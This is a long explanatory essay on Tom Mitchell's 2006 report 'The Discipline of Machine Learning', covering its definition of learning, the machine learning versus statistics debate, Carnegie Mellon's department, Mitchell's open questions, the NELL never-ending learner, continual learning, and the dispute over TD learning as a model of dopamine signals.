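# Tom Mitchell's "The Discipline of Machine Learning" (2006) and what became of its questions

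## The essay, its definition of machine learning, and the new department

Machine learning is the study of computer programs that get better at a task through experience, usually data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. In July 2006 Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a technical report about the field, *The Discipline of Machine Learning* (number CMU-ML-06-108). He had become the first head of the university's new Machine Learning Department that spring. In the abstract, he describes the report as a brief and personal view.

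"The Discipline of Machine Learning" is an essay, with no new experiments or theorems. Mitchell defines the field, distinguishes it from its neighbors, reviews its successes up to 2006 and lists nine questions that nobody could yet answer. The list is a useful record of what a leading researcher thought was still unknown in the field six years before neural networks became its dominant method.

Mitchell thinks the best way to define a science is by the central question it studies. For machine learning, he gives a question in two parts. The engineering part is how to build computer systems that "automatically improve with experience", and the scientific part is what "fundamental laws" govern all learning processes, apparently including those in people and animals as well as machines.

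### Task, performance, experience

Mitchell defines learning in terms of a task T, a performance measure P and a type of experience E. A machine learns with respect to these if it reliably improves its performance P at task T following experience E. He had given nearly the same definition in his 1997 textbook, *Machine Learning*, but without the word "reliably".

One of the essay's examples is mail sorting. Mitchell reports that by 2006 machines sorted over 85% of handwritten letters in the United States, using software trained on a very large data set to read addresses. The task T is to take a picture of an envelope and output its destination. P might be the share of envelopes the software sends to the right place, and E is a collection of envelope pictures, each paired with the address a person read from it. If the software misroutes 10% of envelopes before training and 2% afterwards, it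 has learned, provided the gain is not due to chance and the test envelopes are new to it. They must be new because a program that merely stored its training pictures would get a perfect score on those and do no better than before on other mail.

Changing the task T, the performance metric P or the experience E changes the learning problem. If a misrouted letter costs the post office far more than a letter passed to a human clerk, P should reflect that, and software that passes the hard cases to a clerk may score higher than software that guesses at every letter.

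The mail sorter is a case of supervised learning, which means estimating a function from examples that pair each input with its correct output. Another is the early self-driving car that Mitchell (2026) picks in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* as his favorite application of the 1980s. Dean Pomerleau, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network on camera images paired with the steering commands of a human driver. After about five minutes of training while a person drove up a hill, the network could steer on that road and similar ones.

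Experience need not include the right answers. The checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote in the 1950s fits the T, P, E definition as well as the mail sorter does, though no one told it the right move in any position. It scored each board position with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side, and used the scores to look ahead. It adjusted the weights by playing against itself, and in eight to ten hours it learned to beat Samuel.

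The definition is deliberately broad. Mitchell notes that, depending on the choice of T, P and E, people may call the same activity data mining (finding regularities in large sets of recorded data, such as medical records) or programming by example. The drawback is that any program whose score reliably rises with experience qualifies, whatever the reason. The scientific part of Mitchell's question covers why the score rises.

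### Are there laws of learning?

The best-known candidate for such a law is the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. As Mitchell explains, Valiant showed how many random examples a learner needs, given how complex its hypotheses are and how much error and risk of failure its user will accept.

The simplest version takes only a few lines. A learner chooses from a finite number |H| of hypotheses and picks one that fits all of its m training examples. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Add this up over every hypothesis, and the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To push that chance below δ, it is enough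 to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million hypotheses, a tolerated error of 5% and a 5% risk of failure, about 340 examples are enough. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which is why learning from a modest amount of data is possible.

This formula is close to useless, however, for the neural networks that now dominate the field. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in labeling photographs, with a network that had about 60 million adjustable weights. Hinton said on Mitchell's podcast that the best rival methods had stalled at an error rate of 25%, while the network's was 15 or 16%. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the formula requires roughly nine billion photographs to guarantee an error rate of 15%. The network trained on about 1.2 million. More refined theories exist, but the gap gives an idea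 of how much better these networks perform than theory can explain.

In February 2026, Mitchell gave a lecture at Carnegie Mellon that was released as the podcast's first episode. He ended it by conceding a point to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can generalize from examples without some further assumption, and that even the assumption that the future will resemble the past is a guess. Mitchell said the field still has no proof "or anything like a rational justification" of why generalizing from examples works.

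Valiant's theorem does not refute this judgment, because it relies on Hume's assumption. It requires the examples on which the learner is tested to come from the same source as those on which it trained. The designers of a mail sorter can use the theorem to calculate how much data they need if people keep writing addresses the same way, but not to determine whether people will. If people change how they write addresses, the guarantee no longer holds. Mitchell thinks that researchers who paid more attention to this gap might find better algorithms. This is more a hope than an argument, but it means he considers the scientific part of the defining question still open.

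### Computer science and statistics

Mitchell presents machine learning as a natural outgrowth of the intersection of computer science and statistics, and he also defines each older field by a question. Computer scientists ask how to build machines that solve problems, and which problems are tractable. Statisticians ask what one can infer from data plus a set of modeling assumptions, and how reliably.

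Mitchell distinguishes machine learning from computer science, which has mostly studied how people can program computers by hand. Machine learning researchers study how computers can program themselves, from experience plus some initial structure. Computing and learning can also differ in theoretical difficulty, even for the same object. Valiant, interviewed for Mitchell's podcast, gives the example of logical formulas made of many clauses with three variables each. Deciding whether any input satisfies such a formula is NP-complete, so no one knows a method whose running time stays manageable as formulas grow. Learning the formula from examples is still feasible, because the learner only has to do well on the kinds of input that come up in practice and can ignore very rare ones.

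Machine learning is harder to distinguish from statistics. Mitchell writes that statisticians have focused primarily on what conclusions follow from data. Machine learning researchers also ask which architectures and algorithms best capture, store, index, retrieve and merge the data, how to coordinate several learning subtasks in a larger system, and whether the computation is feasible. On this account, both would want to know how far to trust the mail sorter's error rate measured on a thousand envelopes, but the machine learning researcher would also have to build a reader fast enough to keep up with the mail.

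John Langford, a machine learning researcher, replied in early 2007 in *The Machine Learning Department*, a post on his blog hunch.net. He thought machine learning and statistics clearly had different cultures. Machine learning relied on large peer-reviewed conferences, like computer science, while statistics relied on journals, which often took much longer to publish papers. He was less sure that the fields' core questions differed. Their problems had usually been different in the past, but they overlapped, and a number of statisticians were already doing machine learning. He found it reasonably plausible that statistics departments would eventually adopt the core problems of machine learning, which would remove the reason for a separate department.

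This is a weak point in the essay, because what statisticians have "focused primarily" on is only their history, and they could start working on algorithms. Langford still favored the new department for the practical reason that few students can learn everything in both fields, which does not depend on Mitchell's argument. A machine learning department can drop computer graphics and programming languages from a computer science curriculum, or measure theory from a statistics one, and use the time for learning theory, algorithms and programming experience.

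Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor who did much to bring statistical methods into machine learning in the 1990s, commented on drafts of Mitchell's essay. He denies outright that machine learning and statistics are separate fields. In an interview excerpt that Mitchell included in the 2026 lecture, Jordan calls them "two sides of the same coin". He says machine learning leans toward engineering systems that do great things, while statistics leans toward caution, as in a clinical trial where the answer has to be trustworthy. He recalls that he annoyed colleagues who insisted their field was brand new. One of his examples is the ensemble method, in which many classifiers vote on each case. The statistician Leo Breiman and machine learning researchers arrived at it independently, and Jordan sees no sense in asking which field it belongs to. He also complains that people still run machine learning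 methods whose outputs are not calibrated, so events given an 80% chance do not happen 80% of the time. Statisticians have long worried about this problem.

Mitchell did not push back. He replied that machine learning researchers had worked through most of the 1980s almost unaware that statistics existed. He and Jordan had already found common wording in 2015, when they reviewed the field for the journal *Science* in *Machine learning*. Their abstract places the field at the intersection of computer science and statistics, and the review keeps both parts of Mitchell's defining question, describing the laws sought as statistical, computational and information-theoretic. Jordan could accept that without changing his position. He and Mitchell disagree mostly about whether a distinct question makes a distinct field, and Jordan and Langford seem to have the stronger argument on intellectual grounds,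 though the case for a department is a separate matter.

### From a center to a department

Carnegie Mellon had been bringing statisticians and computer scientists together for almost a decade before the essay. According to the department's own history, *Machine Learning @ CMU*, Mitchell and the statistician Stephen Fienberg were the main faculty behind the Center for Automated Learning and Discovery (CALD), which the university created in 1997. Most of its first members came from the Statistics Department and the School of Computer Science, with others from philosophy, engineering, business and biology. According to Iriondo's *History of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon*, Mitchell directed the center until 1999 and Fienberg directed it in 2000 and 2001. Mitchell then returned as head until 2015.

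In June 1998 the university hosted a cluster of eight workshops on learning from data. Their aim, according to the public grant notice reproduced by Grantome, was to "initiate a dialogue" between statistics, computer science and several other disciplines. That fits Jordan's memory of communities that were far too separate. CALD also had 16 industrial sponsors, according to a job advertisement from early 2000 in KDnuggets, a data mining newsletter.

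The center gradually took on the functions of a department. It launched a master's degree in knowledge discovery and data mining in 1999 and a doctorate in computational and statistical learning in 2002, and once it had students it began to hire its own faculty. By spring 2006, according to Carnegie Mellon University, CALD had petitioned to become the Machine Learning Department. The university announced the change on 30 March 2006 in a press release preserved in KDnuggets' *Carnegie Mellon Establishes Nation's First Machine Learning Department* (2006). The new department was one of six in the School of Computer Science. The International Conference on Machine Learning met at Carnegie Mellon that June, and George Mason University recorded that the university used the occasion to formally announce the department's opening.

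The essay is dated July, so Mitchell was explaining a decision the university had already made. There is no evidence that his text led to it. An earlier draft could have circulated with the petition, but the department's history does not mention one.

Few universities copied the arrangement. In June 2017 Carnegie Mellon University was still calling its department the "first and only" one for machine learning. The clearest example of a university that did copy it is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi established in 2019. Machine learning is its largest department, according to MBZUAI's *Our degree programs*. Statistics and data science is a separate department, which admitted its first graduate students in 2025. MBZUAI's first president, Eric Xing, had been a professor at Carnegie Mellon, as Computer Weekly noted.

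One commenter under Langford's post suggested that Carnegie Mellon could easily create a machine learning department because it was one of only five or six places with a whole school for computing. Such a school can make a department out of any sizable area, and Carnegie Mellon already had units for robotics and language technologies. MBZUAI, which is devoted entirely to AI, is an even more extreme case. Splitting off machine learning is a much bigger step where computer science is itself a single department. So the small number of similar departments is weak evidence about whether Mitchell was right that the field has its own question.

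The merger that Langford thought plausible has not taken place at Carnegie Mellon either. The university's statisticians now belong to a Department of Statistics & Data Science, which is separate from the Machine Learning Department. Some professors hold appointments in both, though, and undergraduates can take a joint major in statistics and machine learning.

### The nine questions

Mitchell divides his open questions into five that researchers were already pursuing and four for the longer term, a division that conglang (2016), in *The Discipline of Machine Learning 笔记*, keeps in a reader's outline of the essay. In slightly shortened form they are:

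| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Current in 2006 | Can unlabeled data help supervised learning? |
| Current in 2006 | How can learning on one task improve learning on related tasks? |
| Current in 2006 | How do the various learning algorithms relate, and which suits which problem? |
| Current in 2006 | What is the best strategy for a learner that collects its own training data? |
| Current in 2006 | How far can we have both data privacy and the benefits of data mining? |
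| Longer term | Can we build never-ending learners? |
| Longer term | Can machine learning theories and algorithms help explain human learning? |
| Longer term | Can we design programming languages with learning built in? |
| Longer term | Will computer perception merge with machine learning? |

Privacy belongs to the current questions, although Mitchell comes back to it in a short passage on ethics near the end.

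The question about unlabeled data has had the most striking answer. Unlabeled data are inputs without the correct output attached, such as pictures of envelopes that no clerk has read. They are cheap because the main expense in supervised learning is paying people to supply the answers. Although unlabeled data don't show which output goes with which input, they can help if the inputs fall into clumps. For example, if pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s form two dense groups with a sparse region between them, a few labels are enough to identify the groups, and the unlabeled pictures show where the boundary should run. If the clumps don't match the digits, using the unlabeled pictures can make the results worse.

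Other researchers also gave this question a prominent place. John Lafferty and Larry Wasserman named three major open problems in an opinion piece for the journal *Statistica Sinica*, which the language-processing blog nlpers (2007) discussed that February. One was learning from a mixture of labeled and unlabeled data. The other two, predicting structured outputs such as a parse of a whole sentence and learning from high-dimensional data in which few variables matter, are not among Mitchell's nine. Langford picked out three papers from a leading conference of late 2006 and saw the usefulness of unlabeled data as their common theme. One of those papers was about training deep neural networks layer by layer.

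Self-supervised learning, which takes the correct answers from the data itself, eventually won out over other methods. Mitchell describes the basic approach as removing a word from a string and making the program predict it. Because no one has to label anything, the whole web becomes training material. Hinton had tried a tiny version in the 1980s, using 104 of 112 statements about family trees to train a network to predict each statement's last term from the first two. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, traces the later steps on the podcast. Google's BERT filled in missing words, and the representations it learned proved useful for many kinds of language tasks. OpenAI's GPT models instead predicted the next word, which scaled better and led to today's large language models.

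In 2006 Mitchell asked whether unlabeled data could assist supervised learning. Language models instead learn mostly from unlabeled text and are then refined with labeled examples. This approach also answered much of his question about transferring what is learned on one task to related tasks, because much of what a network learns by predicting words also applies to translation and question answering.

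The question of which algorithm suits which problem has become less urgent, though it still has no general answer. Mitchell recalls that around 2010 few researchers still worked on neural networks, and that decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features, were probably among the most widely used methods in business. Within a few years of the 2012 contest, neural networks had become the main method in vision and speech, and then in language. Researchers now choose between families of algorithms less often because neural networks worked, though no theory had predicted that they would.

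The question about learners that collect their own data related to Mitchell's own earlier work. His doctoral thesis at Stanford introduced version spaces, in which the learner tracks every hypothesis consistent with the examples so far. Such a learner can ask its teacher to label whichever example would rule out the most hypotheses. If each label eliminates half of them, twenty labels reduce a million hypotheses to one, whereas by Valiant's formula a learner given random examples needs about 340 and may still end up with some error. Real problems seldom offer questions that split the hypotheses so evenly, and Mitchell listed the best strategy for those cases as an open question.

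## Never-ending learners

Mitchell's first longer-term question is whether anyone can build a machine that keeps learning for years. He complains that researchers usually run a learning program on one data set, then put the learner aside and use the result. People and animals go on learning, and what they already know helps them learn more. He suggests that a robot that spends years in one office building could do the same, first learning to recognize objects at the dark end of a hallway and later learning where to look first for a missing recycling container. He also suggests a program that reads the web, which could begin by learning to recognize the names of people and places and later learn to extract facts spread over several paragraphs.

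Mitchell and his group later built the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which began reading the web on 12 January 2010 and ran for about nine years.

### A definition with constraints

Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues define the idea formally in *Never-Ending Learning* (2018). A never-ending learning problem is a pair (L, C). L is a set of learning tasks, each with its own T, P and E. C is a set of coupling constraints, rules that link the answers to two or more tasks. Each constraint consists of a function φ, which measures how well the answers fit together, and a list V of the tasks it applies to. Over time, the learner should improve on each task's own measure and better satisfy the constraints.

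The example is a robot with two tasks. One is to choose the actions that reach a goal fastest, which it learns while a person steers it by remote control. The other is to predict the result of any action, which it learns by wandering alone. The actions it chooses must lead to the goal according to its own predictions. Because of this constraint, wandering, which takes no human effort, can also improve the robot's choice of actions.

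A system that worked on two small tasks for an afternoon could meet this definition. Mitchell and colleagues therefore add that they are mainly interested in learners that acquire many kinds of knowledge over years, mostly without human labels, and use earlier learning to help later learning. Such a learner should also monitor itself and set itself new tasks, so that its performance doesn't plateau.

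### How NELL worked

NELL's developers gave it a list of categories, such as cities and athletes, and a list of relations, such as which athlete plays which sport. They supplied about a dozen labeled examples of each category and relation, along with 500 million web pages, which they later increased to 1.2 billion. By 2018 the lists had grown to 293 categories and 461 relations. Every day NELL was supposed to extract more facts and to read better than the day before.

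A program that teaches itself from a dozen examples easily goes wrong. In *Never Ending Language Learning*, a set of slides from 2017, Mitchell illustrates this with a program that starts from four cities, including Paris and Pittsburgh. It finds that city names often follow "mayor of" and "live in". It then looks for other words that follow those phrases and picks up San Francisco and Berlin, but also "denial", from the phrase "live in denial". Because "denial" also follows "traits such as", the program takes that phrase as a sign of a city and adds "anxiety" and "selfishness" to its list.

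Coupling constraints are meant to prevent this. If nothing can be both a city and an emotion, then strong evidence that denial is an emotion is also evidence that it isn't a city. The program can drop the mistake before learning from it. NELL had over a million constraints of several types. For example, every athlete must be a person, and in a statement that X plays Y, X must be an athlete and Y a sport. NELL could violate a constraint, but doing so carried a penalty.

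Another constraint required different classifiers for the same category to agree. One classifier for cities used spelling, such as names that end in "burgh", while others used the surrounding words or the layout of the web page. This idea goes back to a theorem that Avrim Blum and Mitchell proved in 1998. Suppose two classifiers use different evidence, and the two kinds of evidence are independent once the right answer is known. Then, if each classifier could learn from noisy labels, a program can train both from unlabeled data and one weak initial classifier, by making them agree. Mitchell therefore already knew of one case in which unlabeled data provably helps supervised learning when he asked in 2006 whether it could.

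NELL ran in a loop with three steps:

1. Each module proposes beliefs to add to a shared knowledge base or delete from it. A belief is a short statement, such as that the Maple Leafs play hockey, stored with a confidence and a record of where it came from.
2. A component called the Knowledge Integrator combines the proposals, checks them against the constraints and decides how much confidence each belief gets.
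3. The modules retrain on the revised knowledge base, and the loop starts again.

This is similar to expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating missing labels and refitting a model to the estimates. The full method would have required a probability for each of about 10^17 possible relations between noun phrases, so NELL's developers limited how many beliefs each module could propose per round. When a belief changed, the Knowledge Integrator checked only the beliefs that a constraint linked directly to it, so a correction took several rounds to spread. NELL had completed 1,064 rounds by 10 July 2017, or about one every two and a half days.

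Some modules learned rules from the knowledge base instead of reading text. One rule was that if an athlete plays for a team and the team plays a sport, then the athlete plays that sport, with probability 0.93. With this rule, NELL could add beliefs it had never read. The rule also became a new constraint linking the tasks of reading the three relations.

NELL could also propose new relations. It could detect from sentences like "Prozac may cause migraines" that texts often link drugs and diseases in this way, and suggest a relation for side effects. It gained 62 relations by this method, after people filtered its suggestions. The developers also decided when NELL should move on to harder tasks. For the first six months, it only sorted noun phrases into categories and pairs of them into relations, and the developers introduced rule learning later. Mitchell's essay had called for research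 on how to construct such a graded curriculum, but people still did most of this by hand for NELL.

### What NELL learned

Carlson (2010) reports that an early prototype of NELL collected over 242,000 beliefs in 67 days, an estimated 74% of them correct. By July 2017, according to Mitchell and colleagues, NELL had over 4,100 learning tasks and about 117 million beliefs, most of them only candidates. It held 3.81 million, or about 3%, with high confidence, meaning that one module gave the belief a confidence of at least 0.9 or several modules proposed it independently.

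Mitchell and colleagues tested separately whether NELL was getting better at reading, since a growing knowledge base does not show this. They recreated NELL as it stood at 12 points between 2010 and November 2016 by retraining it on the knowledge base from each point. Each version then ranked its 1,000 most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations. People checked the top 10 predictions in each list and 40 random ones from further down. Many predictions appeared in more than one version's list, so people checked about 11,000 different beliefs in total.

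The score was mean average precision, which is higher when correct predictions come near the top of the list and is 1 for a perfect ranking. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), the final report on a government research contract, states that the score rose from 0.30 to 0.55. This is a large improvement, but 0.55 is still far from reliable reading.

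It is also unclear how much NELL would have improved on its own. People reported 85,088 mistakes to it during its first 802 rounds, and the developers kept adding modules. The test excluded any prediction that a person had commented on, but each version still trained on a knowledge base that those comments had helped clean. However, accuracy continued to rise as human feedback declined, which suggests that feedback was not the main cause of the improvement.

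NELL's accuracy varied a lot between categories. Over 95% of its 1,000 most confident predictions were right for rivers and body parts, but well under half were right for machine learning authors. Many of the errors in that category were computer scientists from other areas, and NELL had no category for such people that could have excluded them. For positions in a sports team, NELL learned correct examples such as "quarterback", but it also assigned high confidence to the idea that phrases ending in "layer" were positions, including "cloud layer", perhaps because "player" ends in the same letters. Once this error was in the knowledge base, the modules trained on it, and NELL had no easy way to detect it.

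Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other limits of NELL. It had found most of the world's countries within a few hundred rounds, but it kept searching for more because it could not detect that it had finished. Its later discoveries were often obscure. After common emotions such as loneliness, it added "cavilingness" and phrases that were not emotions. It could not reason about time or space, and some of its parts, such as the procedure that found noun phrases in text, could not learn.

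NELL seems to have stopped in late 2018 or early 2019. The newest facts on its home page dated from September 2018, and those on its Twitter feed from February 2019. In the project's online user group, one member asked about an outage on 20 February 2019, and another wrote on 6 March that the server had been unavailable for a while.

### Consistency and correctness

The "layer" error illustrates a more general problem. A program like NELL can check whether its beliefs are consistent with each other and with what it reads, but not whether they are true. If it both reads and reasons badly, the two kinds of error may match. Mitchell and colleagues consider it a key open question under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct.

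Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), give a partial answer. Suppose that several classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names a city. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they make their errors independently, the rate at which they agree is

a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂,

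which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Anyone can measure a₁₂ without knowing any right answers. One pair of classifiers gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to solve for both. Three classifiers form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

Say the true error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The classifiers then agree at rates a₁₂ = 0.74, a₁₃ = 0.66 and a₂₃ = 0.62, and 2a − 1 comes to 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. To find the first error rate, multiply the two equations that contain it and divide by the third:

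(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8, and e₁ is 0.1, as it should be. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make e₁ 0.9. Agreement rates can't rule this out, because three classifiers that are usually wrong agree just as often as three that are usually right, so the method has to assume that the classifiers do better than chance.

The assumption of independent errors causes more trouble. Suppose the second classifier is wrong every time the first is, while the third still errs independently. The first two now agree 90% of the time instead of 74%. The same calculation gives error rates of about −2%, 11% and 35%, though the true rates are still 10%, 20% and 30%. The shared mistakes make the first two classifiers look more accurate than they are, and the third less accurate. Platanios and his coauthors had this problem with NELL's classifiers, and some of their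 estimates were impossible values.

They therefore developed a second method that allows errors to be correlated. The equations then have many solutions, because every group of classifiers has its own unknown rate of shared error. With four classifiers there are 15 unknowns and 11 equations. They choose the solution in which the errors are closest to independent.

They tested both methods on 15 of NELL's categories, with about 20,000 labeled phrases in each, and used the labels only to check the results. When they assumed independence, the estimated error rates were off by 0.0282 on average, which is a lot because the true rates in several categories were below 0.1. The second method was off by only 0.0049 and ranked the classifiers correctly in every category, though part of this gain may be due to a fourth classifier left out of the first test. The second method did less well on brain scans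 of people reading a story, where it was off by 0.11 with four classifiers and 0.04 with eight.

Neither method can detect a mistake that all the classifiers share. Four classifiers that made the same errors would always agree, so the method would estimate that they made none. Logical constraints can help. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a second paper called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, also count violations of constraints as evidence of error. If every classifier labels a phrase as both a city and a drink, at least one of the labels must be wrong, even if all the classifiers agree. NELL did not yet use any of these methods when Mitchell and colleagues described it in 2018.

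### After large language models

Large language models now do much of what NELL was designed to do. They need no list of categories, and they can handle single sentences that NELL could not. NELL relied on finding a fact on many pages to become confident in it, so Carnegie Mellon University had to develop a separate system, micro-NELL, to extract facts that a text mentions only once. NELL's knowledge base was also a logical formalism, narrower in scope than natural language. In a podcast interview with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Mitchell remarks that language models show how effectively natural language represents knowledge compared with such formalisms.

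Language models transfer what they learn between tasks without explicit constraints like NELL's, because they use the same weights for every task. But developers have usually trained a model, fixed its weights and released it, then trained again when they wanted it to know more. This is the practice Mitchell complained about in 2006, although the data set is now a large part of the web.

One reason not to simply keep training a model on new examples is that it can forget what it learned before, because its old and new answers depend on the same weights. Suppose a tiny model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1, and has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It is then trained only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right but gives 4 for the old one.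 Training on both examples together would find weights of 3 and −1, which fit both.

The study of this problem is called continual learning. A common remedy is to mix old examples with new ones, but this takes a lot of computation when the old examples are most of the web. NELL largely avoided forgetting this way, since it retrained its modules on the accumulated knowledge base in every round.

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it becomes worse at learning anything new. In some networks, for example, units get stuck outputting zero for every input, and training can no longer change them. Sutton told Mitchell that deep networks have both problems, and that researchers have mostly stopped talking about them. Mitchell was surprised, and objected that a network trained on images does learn useful representations in its later layers. Sutton replied that these representations are good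 enough to fit the training set but not good for learning, because a good representation would let the network adjust appropriately when new data arrive. Mitchell agreed that learning the right representation quickly for a new problem is still very much an open problem.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a test of whether larger models avoid losing plasticity. The test used GPT-style networks with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The researchers trained the networks on a series of languages and used Vietnamese, which they had held out, to probe how well the networks could still learn. Performance on Vietnamese eventually deteriorated across this range of sizes. Larger networks lasted longer, but doubling a network's size less than doubled the time before the decline. The researchers also found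 a loss of plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout, so abrupt changes in the data are not the only cause.

They conclude that size alone is unlikely to prevent the problem. If the trend continues, it may even get worse with scale. The decline starts later in larger models, but developers tend to increase training data roughly in proportion to model size, which is faster than the delay grows. However, today's leading models are probably hundreds or thousands of times larger than the largest network in the experiment, and the trend could change over that range.

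Developers can avoid both problems by leaving the model's weights unchanged and keeping new information in an external memory. The system saves notes as text, and software later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The notes don't overwrite anything the model has learned, and people can read and correct them. They work well for facts, such as a product's new name, but less well for skills such as playing chess, which takes more than knowing the rules.

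A language model that keeps notes still learns by Mitchell's definition, provided the notes reliably improve its performance. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that a learner with fixed parts may reach a plateau where it can't improve further without changing those parts. One of NELL's fixed parts was its procedure for finding noun phrases, while in a language model that learns only through notes, the whole network is fixed.

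## Human learning, programming languages and perception

Mitchell modeled his never-ending learner on people and animals. His next longer-term question is whether machine learning theories and algorithms can help explain how people and animals learn. His chief evidence is that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers, predicts surprisingly well how certain brain cells behave.

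### Dopamine and temporal difference learning

These cells are dopamine neurons, which release the chemical dopamine into brain areas involved in motivation. The algorithm is temporal difference (TD) learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, partly to explain data on animal behavior.

A TD learner assigns each state a value V, its prediction of the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. It doesn't wait for all the rewards to arrive before it corrects a prediction. At each step it computes an error from two successive predictions:

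δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state).

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the learner discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things are going better than predicted, and the learner raises V(state) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a light comes on, there is a pause, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. Set γ to 1, start every prediction at 0 and correct each one by half the error. Assume also that the light comes at unpredictable times and that the gap between trials always has a value of 0. The errors are then:

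| Trial | Light comes on | Pause begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second, reaching the pause therefore produces an error, which raises the value of the light. In the end the only error is at the light, because nothing predicts it.

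In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow much the same pattern. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the monkey got juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light that came before the juice and no longer responded to the juice itself. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate at exactly the time the juice was due.

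TD learning also explains a result called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

### The dispute over dopamine

The strongest challenge comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn by looking back. When a reward arrives, the animal checks its memory for what came before. It learns how often the cue precedes the reward, and then converts this into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

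P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

In this model, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause, not that a reward differed from what the animal predicted.

The two theories make different predictions for eleven tests that Jeong and her coauthors ran in mice. In one, they gave drops of sugar water at random times to mice that had never had any. The TD error should be largest at the start, when the mice expect nothing, and then fall a little. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. In another, the researchers suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward. TD learning predicted that the mice wouldn't learn, but all of them did.

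They also looked for the gradual shift shown in the table, in which the error moves through the pause to the light, but didn't find it. A group that included Naoshige Uchida of Harvard, however, had reported such a shift the same year.

Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every version of TD learning. The theory doesn't specify which states an animal's brain distinguishes, so its defenders can try other sets of states until one fits.

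Uchida's laboratory replied by proposing a different set of states. The table sets the value of the gap between trials to zero. If animals also predict rewards during the gap, the error at the cue is γV(cue) − V(gap), and the response to the cue should shrink when the gap becomes more rewarding. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mice that had learned that an odor, A, led to water 75% of the time. One group then got extra water without warning in trials that had previously been blank, while another got the same extra water after a new odor, C.

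Mice that got the extra water without warning licked less in response to odor A, and their dopamine response to it fell. In the other group, licking hardly changed and the dopamine response fell less. A theory based on how often odor A precedes a reward doesn't explain this difference, because half of all rewards now followed odor A in both groups. TD learning can explain it, because unannounced water makes the gap more valuable, while announced water makes odor C more valuable.

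Not every TD model predicts this correctly. One that assumes mice can time the whole task perfectly predicts a drop in both groups. This difference between models' predictions gives some support to the complaint that TD learning is too flexible. Qian and colleagues partly answer the complaint with their finding that neural networks trained by TD learning developed states similar to those in their best hand-designed model.

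### Time scales, fear and forgetting

Mitchell also thought machine learning researchers could learn from animals. He wrote that the field's theories did not yet cover motivation, fear, urgency, forgetting or learning over multiple time scales.

Namboodiri's laboratory has since studied how the time between rewards affects learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a quarter-second tone preceded a drop of sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, about 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, about 600 seconds apart. The first group began licking in anticipation after 94 trials on average, and the second after only 8.8. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half in total, so the extra trials did not speed up learning. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after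 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

The number of trials per day doesn't explain this, because mice that had only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly as the first group. Rewarding only half the tones didn't slow learning. Those mice learned after about 45 rewards, which took roughly as many tones as mice rewarded every time needed. The rule is less accurate with an hour between trials, when it predicts learning after 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

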